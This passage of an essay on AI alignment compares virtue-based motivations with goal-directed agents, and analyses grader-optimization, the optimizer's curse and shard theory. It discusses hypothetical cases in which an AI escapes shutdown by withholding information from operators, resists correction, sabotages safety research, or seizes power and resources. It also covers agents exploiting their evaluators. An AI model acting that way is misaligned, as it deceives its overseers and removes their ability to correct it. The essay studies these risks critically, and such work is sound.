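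Another participant in MacDermott's thread doubted that a virtue could motivate anything. On this view, a virtue is a pattern of behaviour that some other motive produces, and the simplest way to build a loyal friend is to write code for each situation a friend might meet. Such a program would not seek power, because its programmers would specify every behaviour separately, but they would have to write more code for every new kind of situation. Designers want a virtue that extends to new cases as a goal does, but that the agent does not pursue as a goal.

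### Promoting mathematics mathematically

Grietzer starts from practices, a term he takes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. A practice, such as mathematics, friendship or athletics, is a network of actions together with the habits, resources and standards of judgement that go with them. A mathematician deciding what to work on is trying to do excellent mathematics, and part of what makes a piece of mathematics excellent is that it leads to more. She does this without calculating how to get the most good mathematics into the universe, or treating her work as a ritual whose results don't matter.

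Grietzer takes this last idea from the mathematician Terence Tao. Tao lists many merits of mathematical work, such as elegance and rigour, and observes that work with one merit tends to lead to work with the others. He conjectures that a single notion of quality underlies them all. Grietzer compares it to health. A healthy tiger will probably still be healthy in five minutes, because a healthy body maintains itself. This is essential to the concept of a healthy tiger, but it isn't a full definition, since it is equally true of a healthy human.

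From such cases he draws what he calls the material efficacy condition. A quality *x* can guide a practice only if, in ordinary circumstances, the acts with the most *x* are also roughly the ones that do the most to promote *x* in future. The comparison covers only acts within the practice, so it excludes robbing a bank to endow a mathematics institute, even though that might do more for mathematics than any theorem. When the condition holds, an agent can follow Grietzer's formula, "promote *x* *x*-ingly", which means promoting mathematics by doing it well, or honesty by being honest.

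The qualification "in ordinary circumstances" matters. Suppose a billionaire promises 100 billion dollars for mathematical research if Jacob Lurie, a leading mathematician, does some long division by hand. Doing the long division would then be the most useful mathematical act available to him, even though it would be one of the least excellent.

Grietzer also considers someone who dreams of great acting. They could first become President of the United States, since directors would be eager to cast a former president, or they could join a regional theatre, act well, and get invitations from better and better directors. The second route can compete with the first only because good acting builds skills and a reputation that help with further acting. If a virtue offered no such route, an agent devoted to it would do better to gather general-purpose power first.

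So Grietzer can accept that power helps an agent to be virtuous, but his argument relies on virtuous acts helping about as much. That looks reasonable for honesty among people who deal with each other repeatedly, because people trust someone with an honest record, which gives that person more chances to be honest about things that matter. It looks less safe for an agent that could take power easily, because gaining power then takes less effort, while a good reputation is no more useful than before.

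### Excellence as a filter

Another advantage of trying to shape the future only through excellent acts is that other people can reject the attempt. Grietzer contrasts two scientific communities. In one, scientists spread what they believe to be true mainly by submitting research. In the other, they also use propaganda, fraud, threats, bribery and slander. He cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's work on fraud to argue that scientists who cared only about maximizing truth would predictably form the second kind of community.

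Suppose a scientist in each community has the same mistaken theory. One submits a paper, which lets others find the mistake, while the other bribes the reviewers, which protects it. Grietzer describes a flourishing practice as something like natural selection, in which the practice as a whole selects the contributions that last, rather than any one member's theory of where it should go. If an AI had slightly wrong ideas about science but promoted them only through good scientific work, its errors would face the same scrutiny as anyone else's.

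This is a convincing account of why people's errors often do limited damage, but it depends on reviewers' ability to judge the work. Grietzer grants that the filter may not stop the worst contributions, because some bad work is also good at spreading. He adds that it may not deter an optimizer that can simulate the development of whole civilizations. A much weaker AI could also cause trouble. If it could predict which impressive paper would push a field in the direction it wanted, it could steer the field by entirely scholarly means.

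Grietzer also denies that the total excellence of a practice is a quantity anyone could maximize across the universe. If Aristotle's work is the best philosophy ever written, should we fill space with copies of ancient Greece, each producing its own Aristotle? Should duplicates count for less? He thinks these questions have only arbitrary answers, and that a philosopher deciding what to write never needs to ask them. She only has to compare the directions in which her work might take the philosophical practice she belongs to. An agent that used the concept of excellence this way would not rank universes, so it would have no reason to prefer a universe-sized plan.

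### A rule with two limits

Mathematics has a subject matter, which helps to settle which acts belong to it. Kindness and honesty do not, since people can be kind or honest while doing almost anything. Grietzer calls them adverbial practices, because they concern how an agent does other things. They therefore need a more explicit decision rule. For a virtue *x*, the agent rates each possible act *a* by

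*U*(*a*) = *f*(how *x* the act is) + *g*(expected total *x* of the agent's future acts, given *a*).

Both *f* and *g* have upper limits, and the limit on *g* is tighter. Suppose that the virtue is honesty, the limits are 10 and 3, and neither term can fall below zero. The agent might face these three options:

| Act | Honesty now (limit 10) | Future honesty (limit 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest act | 9 | 1 | 10 |
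| A lie that would allow many honest acts later | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| A slightly less honest act with the same prospects as the lie | 8 | 3 | 11 |

The agent rejects the lie, and would do so even if the lie made a billion honest acts possible. But it prefers the slightly less honest act to the honest one. A civil servant makes a similar choice when she keeps quiet about a minor error to keep a job where she can speak up about serious ones.

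In this example, the second term differs by at most 3 points between any two acts, so the agent will always choose an act that it rates at most 3 points less honest than the most honest one available. This limit does not hold for an agent that minimizes its lifetime total of lies.

The limit also makes extra power less attractive. Suppose that *g* = 3*s*/(*s* + 10), where *s* is the total honesty the agent expects from its future acts. If *s* is 100, the second term is already 2.73. Taking over the world might multiply *s* by a hundred, but this would add only 0.27 to the term, so the agent would refuse any takeover that lowered its present honesty by more than about 0.27 points.

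An agent with poor prospects is easier to tempt. If it expects people to shut it down soon and *s* is only 1, the second term is worth 0.27. Escaping shutdown and restoring *s* to 100 would add about 2.45 points. That isn't enough for the agent to choose an outright lie that scores 1 over the truth, which scores 9, but it might be enough for it to leave out something its operators need to know, which scores 7. This is worrying because operators particularly need candour from a system they are about to shut down or retrain.

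Grietzer would treat corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, as another virtue of the same kind. A corrigible agent would then accept correction now rather than resist it in order to remain correctable later. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* distinguishes an AI's ambition, or how much it wants the power that going rogue would bring, from its inhibition, or how averse it is to the ways of getting that power. In these terms, the smaller limit in Grietzer's rule caps ambition, and the larger one leaves more room for inhibition.

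Because the guarantee applies to each act separately, it doesn't prevent an agent from putting off full honesty indefinitely. The agent might be 2 points less honest today than it could be because that improves its prospects for future honesty, and do the same tomorrow for the same reason.

### Searching for the most honest act

The two limits restrict only trade-offs between the present and the future. The agent still chooses the act with the highest total, so it maximizes that total even though it doesn't maximize honesty over time. If the rating of present acts contains errors, a strong search can find them.

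Suppose that one possible statement in a million is a clever deception that is wrongly given a 10, the score for perfect honesty. An agent that considers ten million statements will find about ten of these, and each will beat an honest statement that scores 9, unless the future term favours the honest statement by more than a point. Capping the score doesn't prevent this, because a deception can still receive the maximum by mistake, as the crash at the railway junction did under a capped score.

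On Carlsmith's argument about schmonesty, such a mistake would perhaps do little harm, since an act that an agent wrongly considers honest needn't have any connection with power. But the second term of Grietzer's rule can create that connection. A wide search may find thousands of acts that score between 9.5 and 10 on the first term. That term can separate them by at most half a point, while the second can separate them by as much as 3. The agent's choice among them will therefore depend mostly on the future, even though the rule was meant to give the present priority.

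Grietzer would welcome this if all those thousands of acts are truly honest. He uses "excellently kind" for an act that is both very kind and very good at promoting kindness, and he wants agents to look for such acts. But if some of the top-rated acts are disguised deceptions, the agent will tend to choose the ones that do the most for its own future, many of which will gain it influence.

One possible repair is to give the same score to every act that is honest enough, so that the agent has no reason to prefer a disguised deception for its perfect rating. But the first term then works like a filter, and the second still makes the agent favour whichever permitted act most improves its prospects of staying honest. The agent therefore has a reason to look for gaps in the rule again. Dropping the second term would remove that pressure, but the agent would then have no interest in staying honest.

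Grietzer defends his view by arguing that people know fairly well what kindness looks like here and now, and know much less about what an optimizer would count as kindness in the far future. That is a good reason to trust ratings of present acts more than ratings of distant futures, but not to trust them under any amount of search. He also suggests improving the ratings as the AI improves. Developers would train a model to promote a virtue virtuously, base a new rating system on it, have human experts judge whether the new system captures the virtue better than the old one, and repeat. This would help as long as the experts could still recognize the mistakes that a stronger model might exploit.

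*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* asks whether agents trained by standard methods can avoid turning all ethical guidance back into a single number, and suggests that if they can't, the fault may lie in the methods. It describes one technique that at least uses the number differently. In affinity-based reinforcement learning, the agent maximizes

expected reward − λ · (distance from a virtuous template),

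where the template gives the probability of each action for a virtuous agent, and λ sets how strongly the agent must stick to it. In a simple game inspired by *Papers, Please*, in which the agent risked arrest, raising λ made it choose the honest action more often, until it did so about as often as the template.

The penalty applies to departures in both directions, so an agent would also lose points if it chose the "honest" action much more often than the template does, and it would have no reason to become fanatical about honesty. This is close to soft optimization with virtuous behaviour as the default, and it shares the weakness that somebody must supply the default. The paper acknowledges that writing a good template becomes difficult as tasks grow more complex.

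### Does harvesting Earth count as doing mathematics?

An AI that promotes mathematics only through mathematical acts should have no reason to bribe reviewers. But Grietzer admits it is hard to say which acts are mathematical. A mathematician working on a proof picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office and perhaps buys amphetamines. An AI working on a proof might open a programming console, search the web for new papers, or harvest Earth for computing power. If every step towards a proof counts as doing mathematics, the restriction no longer excludes anything.

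Grietzer thinks the question has a complicated answer. Practices may resemble organisms, in that their own activity really differs from what they take in from outside. A practice also depends on support practices, such as raising money, building offices and training newcomers, which have their own standards. For example, a good couples' therapist's work is closely tied to the couple's relationship but clearly distinct from it. By analogy, an AI that needed more computers to prove theorems would have to get them as a good supplier would, and could not justify its methods by the quality of the theorems.

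That still leaves everyone outside the practice unprotected. Grietzer imagines an AI on Mars that gives excellent therapy to a married couple there, and harvests Earth to become even better at it. Treating all of human flourishing as one practice would include everyone, but he doubts that the concept of a practice still works on that scale. He turns instead to the general virtues, arguing that different practices can coexist because people go about all of them carefully, kindly, respectfully and honestly.

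So kindness and respect protect Earth, and excellence in mathematics or therapy adds little protection. This makes the proposal less distinctive, but perhaps more plausible. Harvesting an inhabited planet is so unkind that even a badly distorted idea of kindness should rule it out, much as Carlsmith expects schmonesty to rule out the lies that matter most.

Slower routes are harder to exclude. An AI might buy land and power stations one at a time, at generous prices, from owners who were glad to sell. Each purchase could score well for kindness and honesty, even if together they left people with little control over their planet. An agent with a sound idea of respect would presumably notice where the purchases were leading. It is much less clear whether an agent with a slightly wrong idea of respect would notice, and the general virtues are not backed by any further practice that would catch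 the mistake.

### Would a miss be cheaper?

In *Aligning to Virtues*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo compares the power struggles that different kinds of AI would create. AIs with goals would come into conflict with people who don't share those goals, or who doubt that the AIs will keep to them after gaining power. People would also struggle over who writes the rules for rule-following AIs and who gives orders to obedient ones. Ngo would rather be governed by politicians with integrity, honour and kindness than by politicians who pursue goals, follow fixed rules or obey orders, and he thinks this is a reason to aim for similar virtues in AI.

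He also sees virtues as more flexible versions of rules. Someone who follows a rule against lying may still mislead people with true statements, but someone whose character is honest will try to ensure that others understand them correctly. If an AI could learn this kind of honesty, it would help with the nearest unblocked strategy, because the AI would avoid neighbouring acts that a rule against lying permits, such as misleading people with the truth, even if no one had thought to forbid them. An AI acting on virtues can also take account of context. An act that is fine for one AI may be very harmful if a million AIs do it, and an AI that understands its situation can allow for that.

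Ngo concedes that this flexibility makes it harder for developers to tell whether their training has worked. One critic described how an agent might abuse the extra leeway by deciding that an opponent has broken his word, so that attacking him is now justice, or that a group of outsiders lacks civilized virtues, so that dominating them is benevolence. The critic thought that consequentialists have less reason to fool themselves, because a distorted picture of the world leads to worse results by their own standards. An agent that searches hard for acts that the wording of a rule allows could also search for descriptions that make an act seem virtuous, and a more intelligent agent will think of more of them. However, an agent has a motive to do this only if something else it wants depends on the act.

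The same critic made an objection that would apply to almost any version of the proposal. Anyone who could make an AI reliably follow virtues as people intend them could probably also make it value humanity as people would wish, so virtues would be a needlessly indirect target. Another participant replied that virtue seems easier to teach, because people know roughly how to raise virtuous children and can even train dogs to behave virtuously, while it isn't clear what raising a good consequentialist would involve. The critic answered that humans are born with much of the necessary machinery, which AIs lack, and that developers' attempts to make language models helpful, harmless and honest have not worked robustly.

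The skill objection would be decisive if designers could give an AI exactly the goal or virtue they chose. If they are going to get it slightly wrong, they also need to know how much harm the error would do. The same skill might produce either an AI with a slightly wrong goal or an AI with a slightly wrong idea of kindness, and the case for virtues is that the second AI would do less harm. The objection doesn't address that comparison. Ngo's case depends on it, though, and he doesn't say much in his post about why errors in a virtue would do little harm.

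Ngo expects a virtuous AI to preserve its values when somebody tries to train it to cause harm, and suggests that companies might therefore be able to let outsiders retrain their models, or even publish the models, with little risk of misuse. But this may also make mistakes harder to fix, because an AI whose honesty or kindness was slightly wrong might resist correction just as firmly. Grietzer includes corrigibility among the virtues, which would weaken this resistance, since a corrigible AI would have to let people change its other virtues, including for the worse.

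Virtues may also bring goals with them. One committed consequentialist asked whether anyone would want an AI in charge of the US aviation regulator if it was perfectly honest and fair but didn't think hard about consequences. Somebody else replied that a cold calculator with the goal of preventing plane crashes would destroy all the planes and everyone able to build more. Both examples exaggerate a real difficulty. Ngo himself says that anyone who deeply loves a person will naturally try to achieve good outcomes for them, so in one sense aligning an AI to love includes aligning it to consequences. An AI with a slightly wrong form of love might then pursue slightly wrong outcomes, and it would again matter how hard it pursued them.

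### Virtues as saved computation

Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, thinks that virtues such as courage and temperance are amortized policies, or habits that usually lead to good results in the kinds of situation that shaped them. Choosing the best act by its consequences would mean tracing every possible future, which nobody can do. A reinforcement learning agent can approximate this in two ways. It can simulate a limited number of futures each time it faces a choice, or it can learn from many past cases to estimate the best act directly. Researchers call the second method amortization, because the agent does the learning once and then uses it many times.

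Much of this learning happens in a culture over many generations, so nobody has to work out the value of honesty from scratch. Inherited habits have characteristic biases. They may be out of date, or they may survive because they help a culture spread, not because they are good for anyone. Reasoning from scratch might avoid those biases, but it is erratic, because one odd premise can lead a person to a wild conclusion, with no accumulated experience to correct it.

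Millidge's account gives a simple answer to the challenge MacDermott faced. An agent can take the virtuous action without optimizing for virtue by acting on a learned habit. Unlike the loyal friend whose programmers write code for every occasion, it can respond sensibly to situations nobody foresaw. The habit may be slightly wrong, but the agent doesn't search millions of acts for the one where that error is largest.

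That is good news for graceful failure, but it favours the strength explanation. The agent is safe because it acts without much search. Millidge also expects a useful agent to combine habit with calculation, relying on habit in familiar situations, calculating when something is new and uncertain, and then turning what it learns into better habits. The new and uncertain situations are the ones in which a slightly wrong value could do the most damage, and in those the agent would be calculating. (Millidge doesn't want the calculation to serve one fixed goal. He proposes that AI should remain uncertain about what is good and observe firm limits, for instance against irreversible changes and against domination by any single agent.)

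Grietzer would dispute that virtues stand in for a calculation of consequences. Suppose an agent discovers that honesty reliably makes people healthier, richer and better informed. A typical consequentialist, he says, will conclude that honesty only seemed valuable in itself, and that what really matters is health, wealth and knowledge. Such an agent could drop honesty whenever it found a better way to get them. Someone who values honesty as a practice will take the same discovery as evidence that honesty was worth caring about all along. The two agents may behave identically for years, because honesty is usually the best policy for both. They would act differently when a lie seemed likely to bring better results, and a stronger search is more likely to find such a lie.

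### Small drives in place of a large goal

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* that AI systems should do some good without being asked, like a lorry driver who stops to help at a crash. For example, an AI helping to plan a housing development might point out a flood risk and suggest better drainage. If developers tried to produce this behaviour by giving the AI the goal of a flourishing society, it might seize power to achieve that goal. Forethought therefore proposes training built around virtues such as integrity, along with rules such as "proactively flag large risks" and simple heuristics.

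It adds several other precautions. Developers could make each drive active only where it is relevant, so that copies of an AI working in different contexts would have different drives and less reason to conspire. They could rank the drives below human control and below rules against deceiving people or breaking the law. They could give the drives less training on long-term tasks, or write them into the AI's instructions instead of training them in. Only some of these precautions concern form. Giving a drive less long-term training also limits how strongly the AI will pursue it. If such an AI failed gracefully, its developers would struggle to tell which precaution was responsible.

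Somebody still has to decide which drives would do the most good. Forethought proposes that humans and separate AI systems should reason about the consequences, and that developers should then train the resulting drives into the AIs they deploy. They could repeat this if the world changed. This resembles Millidge's combination of calculation and habit, except that the deployed AI does not do the calculating. An error in the separate systems' goals could still lead them to recommend bad drives, but people could examine the recommendations before any AI acted on them. The reviewers would need to be good at predicting what a harmless-looking drive would do in millions of conversations.

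Under this proposal, an AI with virtues may do less good in an unforeseen situation than one that cares about the outcome, and a drive that depends on context may not switch on when it is needed. Forethought thinks the reduction in risk may be worth these losses. It also worries that drives to help society would make sabotage harder to interpret. If people catch an AI sabotaging safety research, they should be able to treat this as a clear sign that something has gone badly wrong, but an AI with such drives might have done so because it believed the results would be dangerous.

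Forethought's main remedy is to put prohibitions on deception and sabotage above all the virtues, so that an AI could never use its good character to excuse either one. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* similarly proposes a hard filter that removes unacceptable acts before a virtuous policy chooses among the rest. Forethought would also consider leaving these drives out of some AI systems that companies use internally to build and test new models, because sabotage there could corrupt the next generation of AI.

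## Can an agent optimize hard without exploiting flaws in its own values?

An agent that searches millions of statements for the one it rates most honest will tend to pick one it has rated too highly. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks a sensible agent would never run that search. In essays from 2022, one written with Garrett Baker, he argues that an agent can search very hard for ways to achieve what it values without searching for whatever it would rate most highly. If he is right, small flaws in its values might do little harm even when it searches hard.

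### A value made of small reactions

Turner's argument comes from shard theory, an account of how values form in people and in trained AI systems. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in some contexts and pushes towards a certain kind of result. According to the short introduction *Shard Theory*, when a shard leads to reward, training strengthens the circuits behind it, which makes the shard more likely to activate again in similar circumstances.

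In Turner's example, a person's valuing of candy consists of perhaps a few thousand small reactions, built up over a lifetime of rewards. One makes the person reach for candy when they see it. Another makes getting candy a subgoal if they are hungry, low on sugar, and considering a plan that could include some. A third makes them salivate if they hear the word "candy" while hungry.

Without the third reaction, the person would still look for candy and eat it. They would also still value candy if the reaction responded to the word "sweets" instead, or began at a lower level of hunger. No part of the person's mind searches for the situation where the missing reaction would have mattered most. Turner thinks people expect a slightly damaged value to be disastrous because they picture a maximizer, whose search would find the damage.

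He grants that some changes would be harmful. If the concept of a flower replaced the concept of candy throughout, the person would eat flowers when hungry. The value can lose parts and still work, but only if its central concept is roughly right.

Steven Byrnes pointed out that an agent with an explicit grader, an evaluator that scores plans, could survive the same damage. Suppose the grader compares each plan with a billion stored patterns and averages their grades. Losing a few patterns would barely change the average. So the candy example shows the benefit of many overlapping parts, which a grader can also have. Turner needs a further argument that a strong search won't exploit the remaining errors.

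He also argues that a value needn't work in every situation. He imagines a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If the man knows this about himself, he can stay away from the house and try to change. A colleague, Charles Foster, noted the drawback that a good influence an AI learns in one context may also stay inactive in another where people need it.

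### The two children

Turner and Baker imagine a mother whose son is misbehaving at school. She can make him care either about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard and behaving well. They call the first boy value-child and the second evaluation-child.

At first, both boys study. Then evaluation-child learns that his mother has a crush on his gym teacher and unknowingly rates plans more highly if they keep her son near that teacher. So evaluation-child works a little less and spends more time around the gym. Once he is far more intelligent, he discovers that if he scribbles certain symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, his model of his mother gives him a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. He now has no reason to do his homework. Value-child could learn the same facts about his mother, but he would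 have no use for them, because scribbling on a blackboard isn't hard work.

Turner calls evaluation-child's motivation grader-optimization, which means seeking plans because an evaluator will score them highly, not because they achieve what the evaluator is meant to measure. The evaluator needn't be a real person or a device that the agent could tamper with. For example, an AI that looks for plans Albert Einstein would praise after long thought is a grader-optimizer, even though Einstein is dead.

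An agent can use a grader to compare plans without being a grader-optimizer, which aims only to find plans the grader rates highly. Someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using his judgement to find something fun. If one plan sounded wonderful only because thinking about it misled him, he would reject it if he realised this, but a person whose only aim was to find a plan he rated highly would still accept it.

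The term also doesn't describe a method of training. Developers can grade an AI's behaviour throughout training, as they do in RLHF, and the grades will shape its motives, but they won't necessarily make it want high grades.

Turner is about 95% confident that developers will not train a grader that can withstand an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He doesn't think a simpler goal would help, because a superintelligent agent that wanted high marks for petting dogs could also exploit whoever gave the marks. He compares this with two people obsessed with diamonds, one who prefers pink diamonds and one who prefers white. Each has slightly wrong values by the other's standards, but he expects that both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent, while an AI that cared only about evaluations of diamond production would not.

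The comparison is persuasive partly because the two people agree on what a diamond is. A case involving a mistaken idea of diamonds would be a harder test.

### The optimizer's curse

Even an agent that sincerely wants to work hard will misjudge some plans. If it picks the plan it rates highest, it will tend to pick one it has overrated, just as a school that admits the top exam scorers tends to admit lucky students. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even when the estimates have no overall bias.

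Suppose several options are all worth zero, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one. Any single estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest one is usually too high, and its average error grows with the number of options.

| Options compared | Average error of the highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
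| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | about 2.0 |
| 1,000 | about 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | about 4.9 |

The figures up to ten come from Smith and Winkler. The figure at 30 comes from a textbook quoted in Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), and the last two rows extend the same calculation.

The curse doesn't require the options to be equally good. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let *V* be an option's estimated value and μ its true value. Let *c* be the option with the highest estimate and *b* the option that is really best. Then

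*V*(*c*) − μ(*c*) ≥ *V*(*c*) − μ(*b*) ≥ *V*(*b*) − μ(*b*).

The first step holds because *b* is truly at least as good as *c*, and the second because *c*'s estimate is at least as high as *b*'s. The estimate of *b* is right on average, so the last expression averages zero. The error in the chosen option's estimate therefore averages zero or more.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options differ more in true value. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the average error falls from 0.85 to 0.54. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives this second figure in place of the 0.22 originally printed. The curse is also weaker when the options share errors. For example, two equally good options might each have an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. The agent would then overrate its choice 75% of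 the time if the errors were independent, but only 50% of the time if they always matched.

A reader of Muehlhauser's post illustrated how the curse can change a decision. Ten boxes contain gold coins, and each has a label estimating how many. One label is exact and reads 50. The other nine may be wrong by up to 19 coins in either direction, and the highest of them reads 60. All nine of those boxes contain 45 coins, so a person who trusts the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

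Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation, giving noisier estimates less weight. This removes the average disappointment if the prior is right, but Ben-Haim asks where the prior would come from. If the prior is badly wrong about some plans, a wide search will tend to find those plans.

Turner accepts that no agent can avoid the curse entirely, but he thinks its severity varies enormously. If he chooses among three research projects while in a bad mood, he may pass over the best one, but he doesn't expect the mistake to be fatal. In his view, grader-optimization and ranking every possible plan both make the curse as severe as possible.

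### A planner that edits its plans

To show that there is an alternative, Turner sketched some code for an agent that values diamonds, while admitting that it leaves a lot out. The agent works roughly as follows:

1. It starts with a plan to do nothing, predicts the results, and has its diamond shard score them.
2. It generates five possible changes to the plan.
3. It predicts the results of each changed plan, and keeps a change if the diamond shard gives those results a higher score.
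4. It repeats this until it can't find an improvement, then carries out the plan.

(As printed, the code scores the old plan again at the third step instead of the changed one, so it would never accept an improvement. The comments in the code make the intention clear.)

The resulting plan can be about planning. The agent might decide to look for diamonds nearby, or to run a different kind of search for better ways to make them.

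This agent edits a plan in small steps and never lists every possible plan, but that protects it less than one might expect. Suppose all the plans are worth the same and the errors in their scores are independent. Because the agent keeps a change only if the score rises, after 200 rounds of five proposed changes it has the highest-scoring plan out of about a thousand. It overrates that plan by about 3.2 standard deviations on average, the same as if it had compared all thousand at once. In practice, successive versions of a plan share many of their errors, so the problem grows more slowly. But if the agent keeps editing, it will keep selecting for its own mistakes unless something steers it away from plans it would overrate.

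### Why would an agent avoid fooling itself?

Turner answers that an agent's values also guide what it thinks about. In his example, value-child's friends are talking about a video game before class at school. The boy predicts that if he stays, he will still be thinking about the game during his maths lesson. He wants to learn, so he asks about a homework problem and starts to walk away. He acts on his concern for hard work by changing what he will be thinking about later.

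A diamond-valuing AI could manage its own planning in the same way. Suppose it considers simulating hostile superintelligences to get ideas from them. One of them might argue for a plan so persuasively that the AI would rate it above all others. Before running the simulation, the AI can estimate how many diamonds it is likely to produce. It will predict very few and go back to improving its manufacturing methods.

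A comment on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* explains this by saying that simpler planners consider what would happen if they carried out a certain plan, but not what would happen if they generated plans by a certain method. An agent that also considered the method would foresee that ranking every possible plan would produce one it mistakenly rates highly, so it would reject that method.

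A simple model shows how this could limit a search. Suppose the agent generates plans whose true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and it judges nearly all of them correctly. But about one plan in a million is worth −100 by the agent's own standards, and the agent mistakenly rates it above all the others.

| Plans compared | Chance of being fooled | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.91 |
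| 100 | 0.01% | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 1% | −0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | −63 |

The agent does best if it stops searching after about 100 plans. Nobody has to impose this limit if the agent knows roughly how often bad plans look good to it and how much it loses by choosing one, because it can then tell that searching further would make things worse by its own standards. It doesn't need to know which plans are the bad ones.

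Turner doesn't think reflection makes an agent immune to bad plans. A critic suggested that value-child might read about brain surgery as a treatment for distraction, ask a friend to operate on him, and die. Turner agreed that the boy could make such a mistake, but said the boy wouldn't be looking for a plan that fooled him.

One shard might also lead an agent to exploit flaws in another. A person who wants a golden laptop may tell themselves that buying it will stimulate the economy and so help people. Their desire for luxury has then led them to a plan that appeals to their altruism by exploiting a flaw in how they judge what helps people. Turner expects this to stop once an agent is smart enough for its values to reach an agreement. Until then, an agent made of many shards may contain the kind of search he wants to avoid.

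### Is this just soft optimization?

Jeremy Gillen, who proposed setting a quantilizer's limit from measured errors, initially doubted that Turner had a real alternative to optimizing against a grader, because he thought any useful agent must do something equivalent internally. When Turner objected that this misread his essay, Gillen withdrew the remark and tried to restate the distinction. He guessed that a grader-optimizer was anything close to a maximizer, and that Turner's agent was a bit like a soft optimizer with extra structure for working out whether to keep optimizing.

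Turner replied that he used "grader-optimizer" differently, to mean an agent whose ultimate aim is to make the grader output a high score. He added that, as he uses the terms, being good at achieving one's goals is not closely tied to approximating a maximizer.

Gillen's guess fits part of the proposal. In the model above, the agent chooses to stop after about 100 plans, which is a form of soft optimization. But a quantilizer keeps to its limit regardless of its values, whereas Turner's agent stops only when it expects to lose something it cares about by searching further.

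Turner's agent can search much harder where it has good reason to trust its judgement. For instance, it could test a million recipes for growing crystals if it had a reliable way to measure the crystals and no reason to think a recipe could mislead it. It would hold back only where a wider search was likely to find arguments or plans that would corrupt its judgement. This account gives some support to the explanation based on form, since it describes how an agent's values could make a strong search safer without weakening it everywhere.

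### Where do the plans come from?

Turner's critics doubted that comparing only a few plans would be enough to make an agent safe. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a useful AI's plans have to be strongly selected somehow. If it considers only two or three, they presumably aren't random, so designers need to know how it came up with them. A process that has learned to suggest very good plans may already have done most of the optimizing.

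Shah also questioned whether Turner's code avoids grader-optimization. The code generates changes to a plan and keeps the ones that raise the diamond shard's output. Shah thought it looked like an ordinary consequentialist and asked what would have to change to make it a grader-optimizer.

Turner's first answer was to replace the diamond shard with a shard that cares about the diamond shard's output. Shah replied that both agents would still choose plans by the output of some predictive model, and that the danger depended on whether the model detected plans that would deceive it. The agent that cares about evaluations might work well if it also gave low ratings to plans that tricked or replaced its grader.

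Turner then argued that the two agents would also think of different plans. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman not only judge plans differently but come up with different ones, because years of caring about different things have taught them to think differently. An AI that had earned rewards by getting high ratings would have learned tricks for getting them and would readily think of studying the grader's code, whereas one that had earned rewards by making diamonds would have had little practice at attacking its own judgement.

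This account is plausible and would explain why ordinary people rarely search for ways to deceive themselves. But as Shah observed, it makes safety depend on what happened during training, which Turner's comparison of the two kinds of motivation mostly leaves out. A designer relying on this account would need evidence about which plans a trained system tends to generate, including in situations unlike its training.

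Another critic asked why starting with a few safe plans and gradually considering more should be easier than starting with all plans and excluding the dangerous ones. Turner doubted that anyone could write a rule excluding every deceptive plan, because a clever enough planner would find a way around it. He expected a reflective agent to avoid plans that attack its own values, but the critic couldn't see what mechanism would make it keep avoiding them as it considered more plans. Turner later said he was still somewhat confused about exactly how to define the difference between grader-optimizers and other agents.

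### Errors that only the designers would recognize

A reflective agent avoids plans that would fool it by its own standards. Byrnes objected that those standards may differ from what its programmer intended. Suppose a programmer wants an AI to make diamonds. A grader-optimizer may exploit a difference between what the programmer means by "diamond" and what the grader counts as one. An AI that values diamonds directly may act on a difference between the programmer's concept and its own. The programmer would see a loophole in either case, but the second AI would think it had found a wonderful new way to make diamonds. Byrnes thought Turner's description seemed to remove this conflict only because it left the programmer out.

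Turner answered that such a disagreement is not an optimizer's curse. If his child likes mocha and he likes latte, the child is not searching for drinks they disagree about. He accepted that an AI that valued paperclips would choose plans that were systematically bad for people who valued love. But he attributed this to instrumental convergence, because the AI would take power away from people and little love would be left.

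Turner is right that these are different mechanisms, but the designers may lose just as much from either. Suppose the deceptive plan in the model is a disaster only by human standards, and the agent truly values it more than any other. The agent then loses nothing by searching further, so it has no reason to stop at 100 plans. If it compares a million, it will choose the disaster 63% of the time.

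The controller at the railway junction could have either kind of error. Suppose it values punctuality, and rates the crash at 1.0 because it has wrongly predicted that both trains will arrive early if they turn. A reflective controller might check this surprising prediction, find the mistake and send the trains straight. But if it rates the crash at 1.0 because it values crashes, reflection will only help it cause one more reliably. A designer who saw only the four scores couldn't tell which error the controller had.

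Shah suggested that an AI might acquire a wrong value if its developers rewarded a plan that produced pictures of diamonds, which they mistook for real ones. They might also reward thoughts about making pretty, transparent rocks because those thoughts happened to lead to diamonds during training. The AI could later fill the universe with clear quartz. Nate Soares similarly expects that trying to train an AI to make diamonds would leave it attracted to glittering things, to stones cut in a certain style, or to being near diamonds. These errors are more like swapping candy for flowers than deleting one small reaction to candy.

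A wrong value needn't be disastrous. Shah also imagined an "almost-value-child", who values challenging work and so enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. His mother would be disappointed, but she could talk to him or to the school. If he could seize resources to create endless challenges for himself, the same mistake might be much more harmful. How gracefully he fails depends on how hard he pursues challenges, what else he values, and whether anyone can stop him.

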